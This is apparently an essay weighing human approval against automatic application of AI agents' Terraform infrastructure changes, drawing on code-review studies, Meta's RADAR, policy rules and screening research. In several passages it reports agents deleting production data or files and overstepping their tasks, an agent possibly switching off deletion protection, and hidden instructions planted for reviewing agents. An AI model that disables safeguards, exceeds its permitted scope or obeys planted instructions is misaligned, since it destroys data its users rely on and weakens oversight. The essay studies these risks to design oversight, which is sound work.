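Evidence from code supports the first claim fairly well. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) used AI agents to turn one team's past review comments into 57 checks, then applied them to about 500 recently merged pull requests. The agents found around 700 issues, 71% of which neither people nor review bots had raised. The missed issues seemed to do little harm. Of the 345 that Cate could trace, 20 were in lines that a later fix touched, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same pull requests. However, the follow-up lasted only two to 42 days and counted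 only bugs, and the agents simulated some of the checks instead of running them.

Five hundred pull requests are far too few to study an event that happens once in 5,000. The case for requiring approval of infrastructure changes depends on such events, since preventing one deletion can justify thousands of approvals that make no difference. Opponents of routine approval therefore need to show that missed deletions are rare and do little damage.

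### What waiting costs

Delay also causes problems for infrastructure changes. A plan can go out of date while it waits, as with the Friday approval. Waiting can also be dangerous if the change closes a port that attackers could use. DORA's point about larger batches applies too, because a week of saved-up changes makes a longer plan to read.

The burden of routine approval depends on the volume of changes, though. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to its growth in merged changes by reworking its testing, monitoring and ability to roll changes back. A company that changes its network twice a week doesn't face that pressure and loses very little by having someone read both plans.

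### What tests and staged rollouts miss

Suppose the company tries the encryption change in staging first. Terraform deletes the staging database and creates an encrypted one, a script fills it with sample orders, and the application connects. Every test passes even though the original database is gone, because it held nothing that anyone wanted to keep.

StrongDM's copied services have a similar limit, since they imitate how Okta or Jira behaves, while the danger here lies in years of accumulated data. DORA noted in 2019 that full copies of production are difficult and often too expensive to build. It added that production failures often come from interactions between components that each seem to be working normally, and that a test environment may never produce those interactions.

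A staged rollout sends a change to a few servers or users first and stops if errors rise. This works well for identical web servers. It is much harder for a single shared network, where one wrong route can cut off every service at once, and a company can't test deleting a database on a small part of it first. A company can divide its systems among regions or accounts and change them one at a time, and such separation probably helped confine Amazon's December 2025 outage to one of its 39 regions. But separation takes money and work, and Grigorev thought even two accounts were too many for one person.

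A second agent could read the plan and object to the replacement. Monperrus concedes that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the change, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. He also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the files it reads, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. Such instructions don't affect a written rule like the one above, although the rule covers only the cases its author thought of.

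These safeguards may work less well as volume grows. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which is based on the vendor's own data, found that quality fell as volume rose in the organisations it studied. It presents this as a counterpoint to DORA's conclusion that strong engineering foundations offer protection.

### What a revert can undo

Lopopolo's claim that "corrections are cheap" is true of most application code, where a team can restore the old version and deploy it again, but for infrastructure, whether they are depends on the resource.

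| Change made by mistake | What Terraform does after a revert | What the revert can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| New cost tag | removes the tag | nothing of importance |
| Fewer web servers | creates new servers | requests that failed in the meantime |
| Firewall port opened | closes the port | secrecy of any data copied while it was open |
| Automated backups turned off | turns them on again | earlier automated backups, which AWS deletes |
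| Database replaced | replaces the database again | the data |

Reverting the encryption pull request in the last row could lose even more data, because changing the encryption setting back forces another replacement. Terraform would delete the second database, which started empty, along with any orders customers had placed since the first apply, and create a third.

### Deletion protection, backups and separate accounts

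Supporters of automatic apply can reply that companies should make these losses recoverable before they remove the approver. The easiest step is to turn on deletion protection, which would make the encryption change fail partway, probably with many of the tags applied and all the orders intact.

However, the protection is itself a setting in the same files. An agent that meets the error could propose turning the protection off, which appears in the plan as a harmless-looking `~`, and then propose the replacement again. Terraform's own `prevent_destroy` stops working if an agent removes the whole block that describes the database, because the setting is removed with it.

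Independent backups do more, because they also protect against mistakes that nobody predicted. They need to be in an account that the agent's credentials can't reach, or the same error can delete both the data and the backups. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's orders, and a backup is useful only if someone can restore it. In DORA's 2019 survey, 40% of respondents said they tested disaster recovery on production infrastructure at least once a year. A company that does test its backups might reduce the harm from a deletion so much that having a person approve every change is no longer worthwhile.

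Separate accounts for staging and production would guard against losses like the one at PocketOS, where an agent working on staging reached production data. They would not stop the encryption change, because the engineer meant it for production. Automatic apply needs credentials that can change production, and if those credentials let it replace a database, it can also do so when it shouldn't.

Applying changes automatically is easiest to defend when a revert would actually undo them and the company has practised restoring its data. It also needs a rule that blocks any change to deletion protection, backup settings or the agent's own permissions. Somebody still has to decide when to make an exception to that rule, and a passed check is not a substitute for that decision.

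## The case for sending only risky changes to people

Rules and models can approve the changes that could do little harm, so that people review only the few that could do lasting damage. The argument for this depends on a few changes carrying most of the risk. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large technology company where engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day. Many are routine, and a small fraction cause severe incidents. Reviewing the routine ones leaves people with less attention for the risky ones.

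Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe this approach as a gate. Rules block some actions and approve others, and any action the rules don't cover goes to a person. They propose sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. By either test, adding a cost tag is less risky than replacing the orders database. They present the gate as a design pattern and did not test it in an experiment.

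Sorting can catch more dangerous changes than universal review, even though it hides some of them from people altogether. Let *s* be the share of destructive changes that the sorting sends to a person. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a reviewer catches one when reviewing everything, and *q*₂ the chance when reviewing only the flagged changes. Sorting catches more when

*s* × *q*₂ > *q*₁

Suppose reviewers who see every change catch 30% of the destructive ones. If the sorting flags 90% of destructive changes, reviewers of the shorter queue need to catch a third of those they see to match that rate, or 60% if the sorting flags only half. So the case for sending only risky changes to people depends on how good the sorting is and whether a shorter queue makes reviewers more careful.

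### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

The largest published example is RADAR, a system at Meta that reviews and merges some code changes without a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company wanted it. Over a year, the average size of a change merged by a person grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together mean roughly three times as much code per developer. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth in volume to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

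RADAR first sorts each change by its author, and it divides changes from programs into three kinds. Fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit everywhere are the least restricted. Once someone approves a script, its changes skip both the risk score and the individual AI review. Edits generated by a language model need individual checks, as do changes from "runbooks", which are stored instructions for an AI agent to do one kind of job, such as removing dead code.

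RADAR then applies its eligibility gates. A runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people in the past 60 days, and it can merge only a limited number of changes a day. If a person wrote the change, they must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, so that somebody is responsible if it goes wrong. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that needs additional reviews and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law behind many financial audits. It also keeps a list of runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas, and never merges their changes automatically.

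A change that gets this far receives a Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident ("diff" is Meta's word for a change). Meta sets the cut-off as a percentile, so at P5 only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores can pass. The default is P5 for changes that people write, P20 for most AI sources and P50 for runbooks with a strong record.

A language model then reads the code and assigns each edit to a safe or risky category. Safe categories include formatting, comments and added tests, while risky ones include logic errors and security holes. To pass, a change must have every edit classed as safe, and the model must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. RADAR then runs deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time, before it merges anything. Changes from programs also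 wait for a set period during which a person can reject them. Some human-written changes can merge at once and be reviewed afterwards, and those that meet stricter criteria are never reviewed.

### What RADAR's results can and can't show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote. The approval rate reached 60.31% after Meta moved the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Adams and colleagues don't give the rate before the move, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also say that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

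Changes that RADAR reviewed had one third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the rate of production incidents. But RADAR selects changes because they are low-risk, and many of the changes it turns away or never considers are riskier and stay with human reviewers, so these rates are not a fair comparison of automatic and human review.

An earlier test of the risk score shows how large a gap selection alone can produce. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested the version Meta was then using on past changes. The half it rated riskier contained 84.6% of the severe incidents and the safer half 15.4%, so the safer half's incident rate was less than a fifth of the riskier half's. People normally reviewed the changes in both halves. RADAR adds many more filters, so it could plausibly produce a much wider gap even if its own review caught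 nothing.

A fair test would take changes that RADAR is ready to merge, send a random half to people anyway and compare the incidents. Adams and colleagues did not assign changes at random, and they warn that unobserved differences could have influenced the results. They report in a footnote that experts reviewed all the production incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them, though the wording is awkward. The company's own staff made this judgement in hindsight, but it is more relevant to whether human review would prevent incidents than the ratio of one to fifty.

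The results are still good evidence that a company with Meta's tests and staged releases can merge hundreds of thousands of simple code changes this way with few incidents. They provide little evidence about infrastructure, because RADAR's filters for human-written changes block some configuration files, and the safe categories are things like comments and dead code, which have no obvious equivalent in a database.

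### Sorting an infrastructure plan

RADAR's models also use the wrong input for this purpose, code changes instead of plans. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, tests whether the code change alone can predict risk, partly because a score based only on the change also works for new projects with no history. For the encryption change, the same approach would miss the deletion, which appears only in the plan.

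Several tools already sort plans. In Spacelift's *Plan policy*, a "deny" rule fails a run, while a "warn" rule can hold a run for human review when it would otherwise deploy automatically. What matters is what the rules count. The encryption-and-tags plan would fare quite differently under four published schemes:

| Scheme | Would a person see the plan? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp's sample conditions | yes | it touches production and has more than four changes |
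| Bhagvanthakur's risk tiers | yes | storage encryption is in the "High" tier |
| Terrakube's deletion count | no | it deletes one resource, and the limit is five |
| Open Policy Agent's sample score | perhaps, but because of the tags | deleting a database adds nothing to the score |

HashiCorp's *deployment_auto_approve block reference* gives the first scheme as an example for teams to adapt. A plan passes automatically only if it has fewer than five changes, removes nothing and is not for production. Another example requires the database component to have no changes. That rule would also catch an agent turning off backups, but it would send every new tag on a database to a person.

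Bhagvanthakur (2026) designed the risk tiers in *Demo* for drift, meaning differences between the infrastructure files and the real resources, but they suit proposed changes too. Changes to network rules and permissions are "Critical", and changes to tags are "Low". When several settings change on one resource, the most serious change decides its tier, so adding a tag can't lower the tier of an encryption change.

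Terrakube, a platform for running Terraform, pauses a run for approval if the plan has more than five deletions or a high weighted risk score. A plan that deletes only an orders database would not exceed the deletion limit, so Terrakube would pause it only if the weights gave that deletion a high score.

The tutorial from Open Policy Agent, the rule engine behind conftest, shows how weights can go wrong. Its example policy adds 10 points for deleting a server and one for updating it, and approves any plan that scores below 30. Databases have no weight. If 30 of the 40 tagged resources were servers, the score would reach 30 and a person would see the plan, but only because of the tags. With fewer servers, the plan would be approved and the orders would be lost. The policy also includes a rule meant to hold back any change to permissions, but it matches only the exact resource type `aws_iam`.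 Terraform's types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so the rule would never fire. This is teaching material that nobody should use unchanged in production, but its mistakes are easy to make.

A better rule would treat any deletion or replacement of something that stores data as risky, whatever else is in the plan. It should detect these changes from the plan's action list rather than the stated reasons for each action, because HashiCorp describes those reasons as display hints that may change in later versions. Wider permissions are also fairly easy to detect, because the plan normally includes a setting's old and new values. A rule can check, for example, whether a port is newly open to the whole internet. If Terraform can't determine the new value until the apply, the rule can't compare the two, so the cautious choice is to send the change to a person.

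A rule requiring human approval for deletions would probably have helped the UK's Ministry of Justice (2024). Its cloud team paused an automatic pipeline while repairing Terraform's state by hand, and did not notice a pull request waiting in the queue. When the team resumed the pipeline, the pull request ran automatically, destroyed route table settings and cut off internet routing to the ministry's hosted services. The plan would have listed those deletions, but the pipeline did not require anyone to read it first.

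Terraform applies a saved plan as a whole, so the 40 tag updates can't go ahead while the database change waits for a reviewer. The team has to split the work into two pull requests, one for the tags and one for the encryption. The first would produce a plan of 41 in-place updates, since the database gets a tag too, and that plan could go ahead under a sorting rule without human review. The second would produce a plan containing only the replacement, which a person would review. An agent can split the work with little effort, and this may be the most useful thing a sorting rule could require of it.

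### What the plan doesn't show

A rule can't determine from the action list whether anyone depends on a resource. HashiCorp's *Terraform Cloud Degradation* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the company's engineers renamed a database column they described as unused, believing this was safe, and the application began to produce errors. This change was inside a database, not in a Terraform plan, but a plan would have the same gap. Terraform records the links between resources it manages, but it has no record of a script on someone's laptop that reads the orders every night.

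A rule can't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones either. *TAP* (2026), a project on training agents to act safely, includes a test task in which an agent must remove four services from a company's test cluster. Services with the same names also run in production, and the configuration that selects a cluster has recently changed. In one version of the task, the agent's commands reach production. The deletions look the same in both versions, but the user asked only for those in the test cluster. A rule would correctly flag both, but the person reviewing them would still have to find out which cluster they affect.

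### Harmless-looking changes that cut off a service

When people review only flagged changes instead of every change, a risky change mistakenly sorted as safe gets no human review. At Meta, 15.4% of severe incidents came from the "safe" half of changes, which no one would have reviewed under a rule that sent only the riskier half to people. The best model that Abreu and colleagues tested did slightly better and would have missed about 11%.

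There is much less evidence on infrastructure. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes into a test AWS environment, eight of which affected security. Rules sorted the changes into tiers, and sending only the top two tiers to people cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. The abstract gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%. The missed change, which the rules had put in the middle tier, was to the software version that a cloud function runs on. Eight cases are too few to establish a miss rate, and planted changes may be easier to classify than real ones.

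Changes to tags and labels are often safe to approve automatically, and Bhagvanthakur calls them "operationally insignificant", but software can also use tags and labels to make decisions. AWS's *Control access to Amazon ECS resources using resource tags* describes a policy that lets users delete a group of computing resources unless it has the tag `environment=production`. If an agent changes `production` to `prod`, the plan shows a one-word update, but the policy no longer stops users from deleting the group.

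Labels in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, can matter just as much. Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023) quotes Reddit's engineers on an upgrade that removed the label "master" from running machines. Part of the site's network configuration used that label to find the machines that handled routing. One engineer happened to remember the feature during the investigation afterwards. An approver who saw the label in a list of changes would have had to remember the same feature to recognize the risk.

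The objection is somewhat weaker because seeing a label helps only if the reviewer knows what it does, and most reviewers wouldn't. Grafana Labs had an outage after its engineers used infrastructure as code to change an encryption setting on its load balancers. They had tested the change by hand and thought it safe, so human attention alone was not enough. But an occasional reviewer does remember what a label does, and changes that sorting clears without human review lose the chance of that reviewer catching a problem.

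A team could respond by flagging more changes, such as any change to a tag that appears in an access policy. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes raising an action's risk level when an agent does it in bulk, so that creating 50 support tickets counts as riskier than creating one. By the same logic, 41 tag updates would count as riskier than one. Changes to firewall rules are also worth flagging, because Terraform by default deletes the old rules before creating new ones, and Cloud Posse's *The Difficulty of Managing AWS Security Groups with Terraform* warns that this interrupts service. But each addition gives people more changes to review, and a team that edits its firewall every day will soon be reading plans every day again.

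### Looser thresholds

Teams that sort changes have a constant reason to send fewer of them to people, because they see the savings every day but rarely see a danger they missed. Meta's history fits this pattern. Its risk score began as a way to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when the company otherwise stopped merging. Meta (2025) says the score has since helped it end major freezes. Adams and colleagues count about 20 features that now use the score, and they describe the threshold's move from the 25th to the 50th percentile. One organisation within Meta has relaxed the threshold so far for changes from programs that the score effectively no longer affects the decision, which now depends on the language model and the other checks.

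Loosening may have been the right decision each time. Adams and colleagues found no sign that safety got worse, and with more than 300,000 merged changes they had a reasonable chance of noticing if it had. A smaller company makes too few changes to have that chance. If a team clears *n* changes without a loss, it can be about 95% confident only that the true rate of losses is below 3 ÷ *n*. A team that clears 50 infrastructure changes a week for a year without a loss can rule out rates above roughly one in 870. To rule out one in 5,000, the rate in the earlier cost example, it would need 15,000 changes, or almost six years, without a loss. If such a team has had no losses since it raised the threshold, that is weak evidence for raising it again.

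### Staged rollout and track records

Supporters can answer that sorting doesn't have to be perfect if a later safeguard catches the risky changes it misses. A staged rollout works well for updates that look harmless, because a broken label or firewall rule usually causes a visible failure within minutes. In an incident at the Ministry of Justice (2020), engineers were upgrading a Kubernetes cluster by replacing its controlling machines one at a time. The second replacement failed because a missing label caused a security rule to block essential software. Replacing one machine at a time kept the cluster running, but on a single controlling machine. Rolling back didn't help, because every new machine had the same problem until the team found the missing label.

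Staged rollout doesn't protect the orders database, for the same reasons that tests and partial releases miss deletions. But rules and staged rollout complement each other, because rules can find deletions, which a rollout can't reverse, and a rollout can expose the broken labels that rules overlook. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and cloud operations, calls for stricter staged rollout, rollback and independent checks as an agent gets more authority. It also finds the evidence fairly strong for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configuration.

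The other reply is to use track records. RADAR evaluates each runbook by its own history, so it can block one that people keep reverting while a similar one continues to run. An infrastructure team could do the same for repeated jobs, such as a weekly update of server images or a script that adds cost tags. The encryption request is a one-off with no record, so it would go to a person by default. This seems a sensible way to handle changes that nobody has written a rule for. It needs enough history to be informative, though, and 60 clean days of a weekly job amount to only eight or nine runs. A team should also restart the count when it switches the agent to a new model, since the old record reflects the previous model's work.

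### Whether flagged changes get a better review

The argument for sorting also assumes that people use the time they save to review the remaining changes more closely. Meta tested something close to this in a randomised trial, reported by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The trial covered 15,794 changes that the risk score put in the riskiest 5%. About half got the usual review. The rest got an additional recommended reviewer, and a warning appeared if the author tried to merge without dealing with the risk. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

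Reviewers of the second group wrote 6.18% more comments, and authors abandoned 13.09% more of their changes. The number of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. The time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%, and outright rejections did not change significantly.

These improvements are modest, but random assignment makes them much more convincing than the comparison between RADAR and everything else. However, Paraspatki and colleagues measured how people reviewed changes, not whether fewer incidents followed. A lower risk score could mean that a change was safer, or only that someone reworked it until the model no longer flagged it. The trial also excluded configuration changes, which are the most similar to Terraform changes.

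Engineers complained that the additional reviewer often lacked the relevant context. Meta then built a new recommender that favours people who have worked on the same files and with the same author. In a second trial, the reviewers it chose commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more changes. The equivalent for the encryption change would be to send the plan to someone who works on the order system.

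## Whether reviewers find a destructive change in a long plan

Sending the encryption plan to someone who works on the order system helps only if that person notices the database among 40 tag updates. The closest evidence comes from experiments on code review, research on airport and hospital screening, and the permission prompts that coding agents show developers. None of these studies measured how many deletions people miss in Terraform plans. Some of the results apply to plans better than others, mainly because deletions are marked in a plan, unlike bugs in code.

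### Change size and the 400-line rule

Common advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The numbers come from a study at Cisco, summarised in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. For ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers working on Cisco's conferencing software reviewed every change before it went into version control. Smart Bear, which made the review tool they used, analysed 2,500 of these reviews. The number of defects found per thousand lines fell sharply once a change passed 200 lines, and Smart Bear called 400 lines the absolute maximum. It also concluded that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

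The data are weaker than the advice suggests. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post on the full chapter, Smart Bear counted defects in only 300 of the reviews, and reviewers had found none in 61% of those. Reviewers also found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. That alone could make the number of defects found per line fall as changes get larger. Someone who finds ten defects in an hour and then stops will have found 50 per thousand lines in a 200-line change, but only 10 per thousand in a 1,000-line one. The decline may only show that reviewers don't spend proportionally longer on larger changes.

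*A bogus study on code review* (2017) criticizes the graph itself. Its author recovered 213 data points from the original, 147 of which showed no defects. Of those 147, 138 were changes of 100 lines or fewer. Finding no defects in a small change is normal, because at the study's average of 32 defects per thousand lines, a ten-line change would contain a third of a defect. The result therefore doesn't really contradict the advice, although the author thinks it does. The better objection is that a widely copied version of the graph has only two points above 400 lines, far too few to justify a limit there. The author still thinks the advice is mostly right, but that these data don't prove it.

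Other research supports this. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites several earlier studies, including one by dos Santos and Nunes in which larger patches did worse on every measure of effective review.

The best evidence is a controlled experiment that Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli report in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. They had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review one small change and two large ones from an open-source text editor, with extra bugs planted in all three. To compare detection rates between changes, they tracked one kind of bug, a method call with two arguments swapped. In the small change, which was 31 lines long, 76% of reviewers found it. One of the large changes, at 490 lines, contained two such bugs, and 32% to 40% of reviewers found each one, depending on the bug and on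 whether they reviewed that change before or after the other large one.

Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could explain part of the gap, but the results hardly differed between the first and second large reviews. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the larger changes overloaded people or made them try less hard. Time spent reviewing was the strongest predictor of how many bugs someone found.

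If the encryption plan is 350 lines long, the ten-minute review in the earlier cost example runs at 2,100 lines an hour, twice the speed at which Smart Bear assumes nobody is reading. A person can skim tag updates much faster than code, because after the first few they know what the rest look like. But the database's entry also ends with the new tag, so a reader skimming for tags will find what they expect there too.

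Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, measured the size of 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects in files instead of lines. With each additional file, the odds that any one file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%.

Fewer comments did not consistently mean more bugs, though. Pull requests with about ten files had the lowest rate of hidden bugs, while those with two or three files and those with more than 20 had about equally high rates. The measure of bugs is crude. A file counts as having had a hidden bug if the next pull request to touch it changed it in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". By that measure, 57% of the files had hidden bugs, which is hard to believe, so the pattern by size is weak evidence.

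### Where the deletion appears in the list

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so whether a reviewer reaches a file fresh or tired can depend on its name. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of file order by asking 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five short Java files containing two planted bugs. One group saw the file with the first bug at the top and the file with the second at the bottom, and the other group saw those two files swapped.

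One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), and when it came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The paper reports this as 64% lower odds, which sounds like a bigger drop than it is because odds compare the people who found the bug with those who didn't. The other bug, a missing `break` statement, was found by 52% when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a smaller gap that could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Over 70% said afterwards that position had made no difference to them.

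This change had only five files, so a stronger effect in a list of 41 entries seems plausible. In the open-source history, however, Rahman, Codabux and Roy found almost no effect of position. The share of files with a later bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, and the overall correlation was 0.022. Their measure of bugs is crude, so the real effect may be larger. Experienced reviewers also may not go down the list in order. Rahman, Codabux and Roy cite an earlier study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the alphabetical sequence.

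The database comes first in the encryption plan, but it could come thirtieth in another. In a terminal, coming first may even make an entry easier to miss, because when Terraform finishes planning, the screen shows the last few entries and the summary line, and the approver has to scroll up to reach the first. If a tool listed deletions at the top of the page, noticing them would not depend on where they fell in the plan.

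### Facts the reviewer has to combine

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Baum and colleagues measured it in 45 of their participants by having them remember letters while solving arithmetic problems. People with higher scores found somewhat more of the bugs that a reader can detect only by combining several parts of the code (a correlation of 0.24). For bugs visible in a single place, the correlation was about zero.

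Reviewing a plan involves both kinds of task. An approver can see from one line that Terraform will replace the database. To work out that the orders will be lost, the approver has to combine that line with facts about the final snapshot, deletion protection and automated backups. None of these facts appear in the plan entry shown earlier, so the approver has to find them in the configuration files or already know them, and then remember them while reading the plan.

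*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a case-control study of the Chromium OS project, found that security defects were more likely to escape review when a change affected several directories.

If reviewers struggle mainly to combine facts, putting related facts side by side should help. Baum and colleagues also tested this, but the results were inconclusive. In their most promising comparison, 18 developers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour when related parts were close together and 5.5 when they were scattered, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A second comparison gave conflicting results. The researchers wanted at least 60 participants but got 50, divided among three comparisons, so the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a real benefit.

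### What a plan shows more clearly than code

A plan marks every deletion and counts it in the total, so a reviewer can search for "replaced" and reach the database in seconds, even if the plan has a thousand entries. Bugs in code aren't labeled. To find the faulty discount rule, a reviewer had to compare the rule's description with its condition and notice that they didn't match.

The size and position effects should mostly disappear when reviewers search the plan for deletions, so the code experiments probably exaggerate how often these reviewers would miss one. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether they would realise that nobody wanted the deletion.

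Other dangers are as well hidden in a plan as in code. One is a change to a long access policy. These policies can run to dozens of lines, and the edit that matters may be a few characters:

```text
  ~ resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "reports" {
      ~ policy = jsonencode(
          ~ {
              ~ Statement = [
                  ~ {
                      ~ Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::reports/*" -> "*"
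                        # (2 unchanged attributes hidden)
                    },
                ]
            }
        )
    }
```

Terraform marks this as an ordinary update and doesn't include it in the "to destroy" count. If the hidden lines give permission to delete files, a job that could delete old reports can now delete any file in any of the account's storage buckets, including the invoices. Finding this line in a policy with 30 statements is much like finding swapped arguments in a long code change, so the results from code review apply more directly.

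Values that Terraform doesn't know until the apply are even harder to review. If one part of a policy depends on a resource that doesn't exist yet, the plan may print `(known after apply)` in place of the whole document, so a reviewer can't check the policy however carefully they read the plan.

### Why people miss rare targets

Unwanted deletions are presumably rare, and people tend to miss rare things. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

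If 99 bags in 100 are harmless, a security screener who answers "nothing there" is nearly always right. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of the research, says that people adapt by requiring more evidence before they report a target, answering "no" sooner, and looking at fewer objects in each image. Part of the problem may be habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get so used to giving the negative response that they make it before they have finished looking. A reviewer who clicks "approve" dozens of times a day could plausibly do the same.

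Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those rates reflect everything that makes the two jobs difficult, not only the rarity of targets.

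Targets in such work can be rarer than in the laboratory. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put their frequency well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. If one plan in 5,000 contains a disastrous deletion, such plans are 50 times rarer than targets were at the 1% frequency Wolfe tested.

Wolfe's group also tried seven ways of reducing the misses. Having two people search together didn't help, and neither did forcing people to slow down. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms. The result for pairs gives companies that rely on a second reviewer some reason for caution, although searching together differs from checking separately.

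A plan stays in view until the reviewer moves on, as the images in these tasks do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such screening images with the brief signals that people watched for in older vigilance research. Unlike a knife in an X-ray, a deletion in a Terraform plan is labeled, so a reviewer who searches the text for "replaced" avoids the part of the effect that comes from giving up too soon.

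The reluctance to report a target is more worrying. Unwanted deletions are rare, although deletions in general may be common, since a team that replaces its web servers every week sees `-/+` constantly. A reviewer who has approved 99 harmless replacements has good reason to expect the hundredth to be harmless, and its entry looks just like the others. The experiments don't directly show reluctance to report such a deletion, because their targets looked different from the clutter around them, but the same reasoning applies.

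### Fatigue from permission prompts

Two 2026 studies look at how developers tire of approving what an agent does. Both concern permission prompts, not infrastructure plans.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because respondents were judging themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests deserved approval.

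In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% said they were less likely to allow an agent to delete files. But they may act differently in practice. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

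*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files. Some describe weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Missing or ineffective user review was a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command that didn't reveal its effect, such as `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever the script contains. Some reports involved both. People write these reports when they find a problem, so the counts can't show how often approval prompts fail.

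The 105 cases show that fatigue tends to lead users to turn off warnings. In most cases, the user had already done this rather than overlooked a warning, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to sessions with hundreds of prompts. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Grigorev's database was also lost during a clean-up of duplicates with the prompts off. A team that tires of approving plans can do the equivalent by turning on automatic apply.

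The 31 uninformative prompts are less relevant to plans, because a plan lists effects instead of commands. Plans also arrive more slowly. At a company with 1,000 plans a month and five approvers, each approver would get about ten per working day, rather than one every ten seconds.

The Chromium OS study is closer to that situation, since its subjects were reviewing proposed changes. Those who had done more reviews were less likely to spot security defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* suggests review fatigue as one explanation, but busy reviewers may also have had less time for each change, and reviewing a lot of ordinary code doesn't teach anyone to recognise security problems.

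### Three missed deletions a month

Suppose a company produces 1,000 plans a month, 1% of them contain an unwanted deletion, and approvers miss 30% of those. The number that get through each month is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 3

None of these studies provides a measured miss rate for infrastructure plans. The 30% is borrowed from Wolfe's baggage task, and the 1% is made up. The result changes a great deal with both:

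| Share of plans with an unwanted deletion | 7% missed | 30% missed | 60% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 a month | 3 a month | 6 a month |
| 0.1% | 0.07 a month | 0.3 a month | 0.6 a month |
| 0.02% (one in 5,000) | 0.014 a month | 0.06 a month | 0.12 a month |

Many of these deletions would only be a nuisance, such as the loss of a test server that someone has to rebuild. The bottom row uses the rate of destroyed databases from the earlier cost example. With a 30% miss rate, a company would still lose a database about every 17 months, even if its reviews easily paid for themselves.

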